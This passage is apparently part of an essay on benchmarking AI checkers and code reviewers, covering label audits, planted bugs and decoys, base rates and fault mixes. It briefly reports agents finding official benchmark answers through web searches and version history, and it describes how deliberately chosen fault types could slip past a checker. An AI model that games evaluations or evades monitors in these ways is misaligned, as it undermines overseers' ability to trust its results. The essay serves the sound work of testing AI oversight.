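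They also asked for the limit by itself, to find out whether the models could calculate it. Three models accepted most of the impossible beams in the main test, including some loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse, yet their typical error in calculating the limit was at most 0.014%. Poor arithmetic can't explain those misses. The equivalent for the delivery plans is a separate question that asks only for the total number of hours. (Newer models did much better on the mechanical problems. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rejected all 70 impossible designs in the original sets.)

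The benchmark also has to ask for the verdict and the reason in the same order in every condition. In three of Mahmud's models, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while telling them to trace the logic after they had given the verdict did not help. If the order varied between conditions, its effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of the instruction.

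### Deciding which items are faulty

In the delivery plans, arithmetic settles the labels, but most realistic items need more than one check. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, from October 2026, shows how much depends on which checks a benchmark uses. Its dataset has 112 historical bugs from 84 projects. A proposed fix goes through four stages:

1. The program must still build.
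2. The input that triggered the original crash must no longer do so.
3. The project's existing tests must pass.
4. A test that the project's developers wrote for their own fix must also pass.

Claude Opus 4.7's fixes stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' test in only 60.7%. Of the fixes that stopped the crash, 32.7% failed the developers' test. A benchmark that checked only whether the crash stopped would label those fixes sound and count a checker's correct objections to them as false alarms.

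Failing the developers' test doesn't always settle whether a patch is wrong, though. In one example, the PHP function `range()`, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on `range(9.9, [])`. The developers corrected how the function recognises types. Another possible patch adds a check where the crash occurred and stops with an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches prevent the crash and pass the existing tests, but the second also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a mixture of number and text that PHP is meant to allow and that the developers' test checks.

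Someone who knows PHP's rules can call the second patch wrong, but a reviewer who has only the crash report could reasonably approve it, much as reviewers approved Django patches that broke requirements the issue never stated. The benchmark should therefore label a plan or patch faulty only if the fault is evident from the checker's own materials or from knowledge that nearly everyone in the field has.

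The scoring software can also be wrong. In another case, an agent correctly fixed a web framework and updated one of its tests. The evaluator then tried to insert the developers' test into the same file, the two edits collided, and the fix counted as a failure. Such collisions can affect about 32% of the cases in a full run. The study recommends recording them as errors in the evaluation, not in the patch. It also recommends keeping the official answers out of agents' reach, after agents found some through web searches and in the projects' version history.

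Independent checks are only useful if they don't share a mistake. Yang and Wang calculated every limit with two separate programs, which agreed almost perfectly. Two sections of the beam meet at its middle support, and both programs used the weaker section's strength there. That is standard engineering practice, but the original problems didn't specify it. With the stronger section's value, 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible. To catch such assumptions, someone who didn't write the item should work out the answer from its text alone.

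Labels can be wrong even after an audit. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated an earlier study of AI code reviewers with six newer models. When the reviewers had to explain and fix what they found, they rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs under the original scoring. Farrag then found that some of the original tests had never run and that 79 programs that had passed the audit were defective. On audited programs with corrected labels, the rejection rate was 5.9%.

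Farrag searched for these defects among programs that the reviewers had rejected. That is sensible, but it can only make the reviewers look better. In a benchmark, people should examine just as closely a sample of the items that checkers accepted, without knowing which checker gave which verdict.

Some disputes will remain. Deleting those items would make the results look cleaner than they are and probably remove more global faults than local ones, since people are more likely to disagree about whether a whole plan makes sense. Giving them a third label, "disputed", and publishing the results with and without them is better. Mahmud reported results both for the 114 designs with reliable labels and for all 120.

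### Planting faults that really do harm

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough method of checking planted faults in code. An AI agent makes changes to a working machine learning project that are meant to worsen its performance. Another process then applies each change by itself to the clean code and runs the program. A change counts as a verified bug if it worsens the final test score by more than a set threshold, and as a *decoy* otherwise.

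Of the 364 changes in the original pool, 97 (27%) had no material effect on the test score. A benchmark that labeled changes by the agent's intentions would have counted all 97 as bugs. When Wu and his co-workers reversed all the changes in each project, the score returned to within 0.007% of the clean score, which confirms that nothing else had broken.

Decoys are removed from the list of faults that a repair agent has to fix. In a test of checkers, they could also serve as edited items that are still sound. A checker that reacts to any trace of editing would flag them, which would raise its false alarm rate. The decoys would need to be rechecked first, because most of them changed the score on a separate validation set, and a reviewer might reasonably object to that.

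BuggyMLE tests changes one at a time, so it can verify a local fault, where one edit does harm by itself, but not a global fault, where edits do harm only in combination. Suppose one edit lets a search function return an empty list, and another removes a check for empty lists that the program had never needed. Each edit is harmless in the clean code, so BuggyMLE would mark both as decoys, but together they crash the program. To verify a global fault, the benchmark would have to run the program with the first edit, with the second, and with both, and find harm only in the third run.

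Running the program isn't always enough to expose a bug. One of BuggyMLE's planted bugs shifted the labels by one place in the final output. The validation score stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. Every model Wu and colleagues examined repaired fewer silent bugs like this one than bugs that visibly lowered the validation score. A benchmark should therefore also match its local and global faults by how visible they are when the program runs. Otherwise, an effect of visibility could be mistaken for a difference between local and global faults.

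### What happens when faults are rare

Half of the delivery plans contain a global fault. In ordinary work the share may be tiny, and this changes what an alarm means.

Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and a checker catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad, and it flags 90 of those. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 sound ones, which is 4,995. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1.8%. In general, if p is the share of bad outputs, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate,

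P(bad | alarm) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

= 0.001 × 0.90 / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

The invented checker has exactly these rates for local faults, with a d′ of 2.93. A person who checked the outputs it flagged would find about 55 sound ones for every bad one, and would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

Farrag gives expected outcomes for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, which is more useful to a reader than error rates alone. When the reviewers had to explain and fix, they accepted 0.8% of buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of correct ones. At those error rates, about 65% of their rejections would be right if 10 in 100 programs were buggy, but only about 1.7% if one in 1,000 were. The benchmark should report its results for several different proportions of flawed outputs.

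A benchmark also needs more sound items when faults are rare. If one output in 1,000 is bad, the invented checker would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. A test with 100 sound plans is too small to distinguish that rate from 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a checker's rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 sound items, even if it raised no false alarms. The extra items could be ordinary outputs without the four versions, and people would need to examine only the ones the checker flags.

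Whether more alarms are worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Chen and colleagues found that a detailed account of the assistant's checks reduced misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. They calculated that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, this tradeoff is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one recommendation in 1,000 were bad, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

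### Accidental and deliberate faults

All of these rates are averages over a particular mix of faults. Suppose accidental faults come in two types. Type A makes up 90% of them, and the checker catches 99%. Type B makes up the other 10%, and the checker catches 20%. The average detection rate is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.911

or about 91%. If somebody who wanted the faults to go unnoticed produced only type B, the checker would catch 20%. It would be no worse at its job than before. Only the mix would have changed.

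The average doesn't even guarantee the 20%. With an average of 91.1%, the checker misses 8.9% of accidental faults, so any type that makes up less than 8.9% of them could go undetected every time. Adding more accidental faults in the same proportions wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

The benchmark results should include the detection rate for each type of fault as well as the average, and the lowest of these rates deserves the most attention. The checker could still do worse on types of fault that rarely or never arise by accident, since those won't be in the test. Supporting a claim about deliberate faults requires a separate test with faults chosen to get past the checker.

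### Are planted faults too artificial?

The obvious objection is that people or programs would plant the faults, and real faults may differ. Mahmud found good evidence of a difference by comparing real bugs, written by AI code generators, with simple planted ones, such as a swapped operator, in the same 42 designs. The 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only nine of 504 planted ones. Mahmud attributes this to planted bugs changing one visible symbol, whereas real ones sit in plausible-looking code written by the generator.

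*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger difference in a system that answers questions by querying a database. The system's AI-based checks withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced by itself. The 70% to 90% figure is partly inflated, because the system already withheld about a third or more of the correct answers before anyone planted errors in them.

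The usual defence of planting bugs is practical. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and AI bugs, plants its AI bugs because researchers can rarely confirm the origin of enough natural ones. Planting also provides the sound twins that this design needs. Making the planted bugs more realistic helps too. A machine learning practitioner reviewed 30 of BuggyMLE's bugs and judged 27 plausible in real projects.

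This benchmark measures whether checkers miss more global faults than local ones, not how many real faults they miss. If planting faults makes both kinds easier to catch to the same degree, the gap between them will still show. But planting may not affect both equally. If a planted local fault is a single conspicuous symbol and a planted global fault is spread over parts that look sound, the benchmark would exaggerate the gap.

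That can be tested with a smaller set of natural faults. People would collect AI outputs that turned out to be wrong, and sort the faults into local and global before any checker saw them. They would also rate each fault for obviousness and seriousness, as with the planted ones. If checkers did worse on global faults than on local ones in the planted set but not in the natural set, the most likely cause would be the way the faults were planted.
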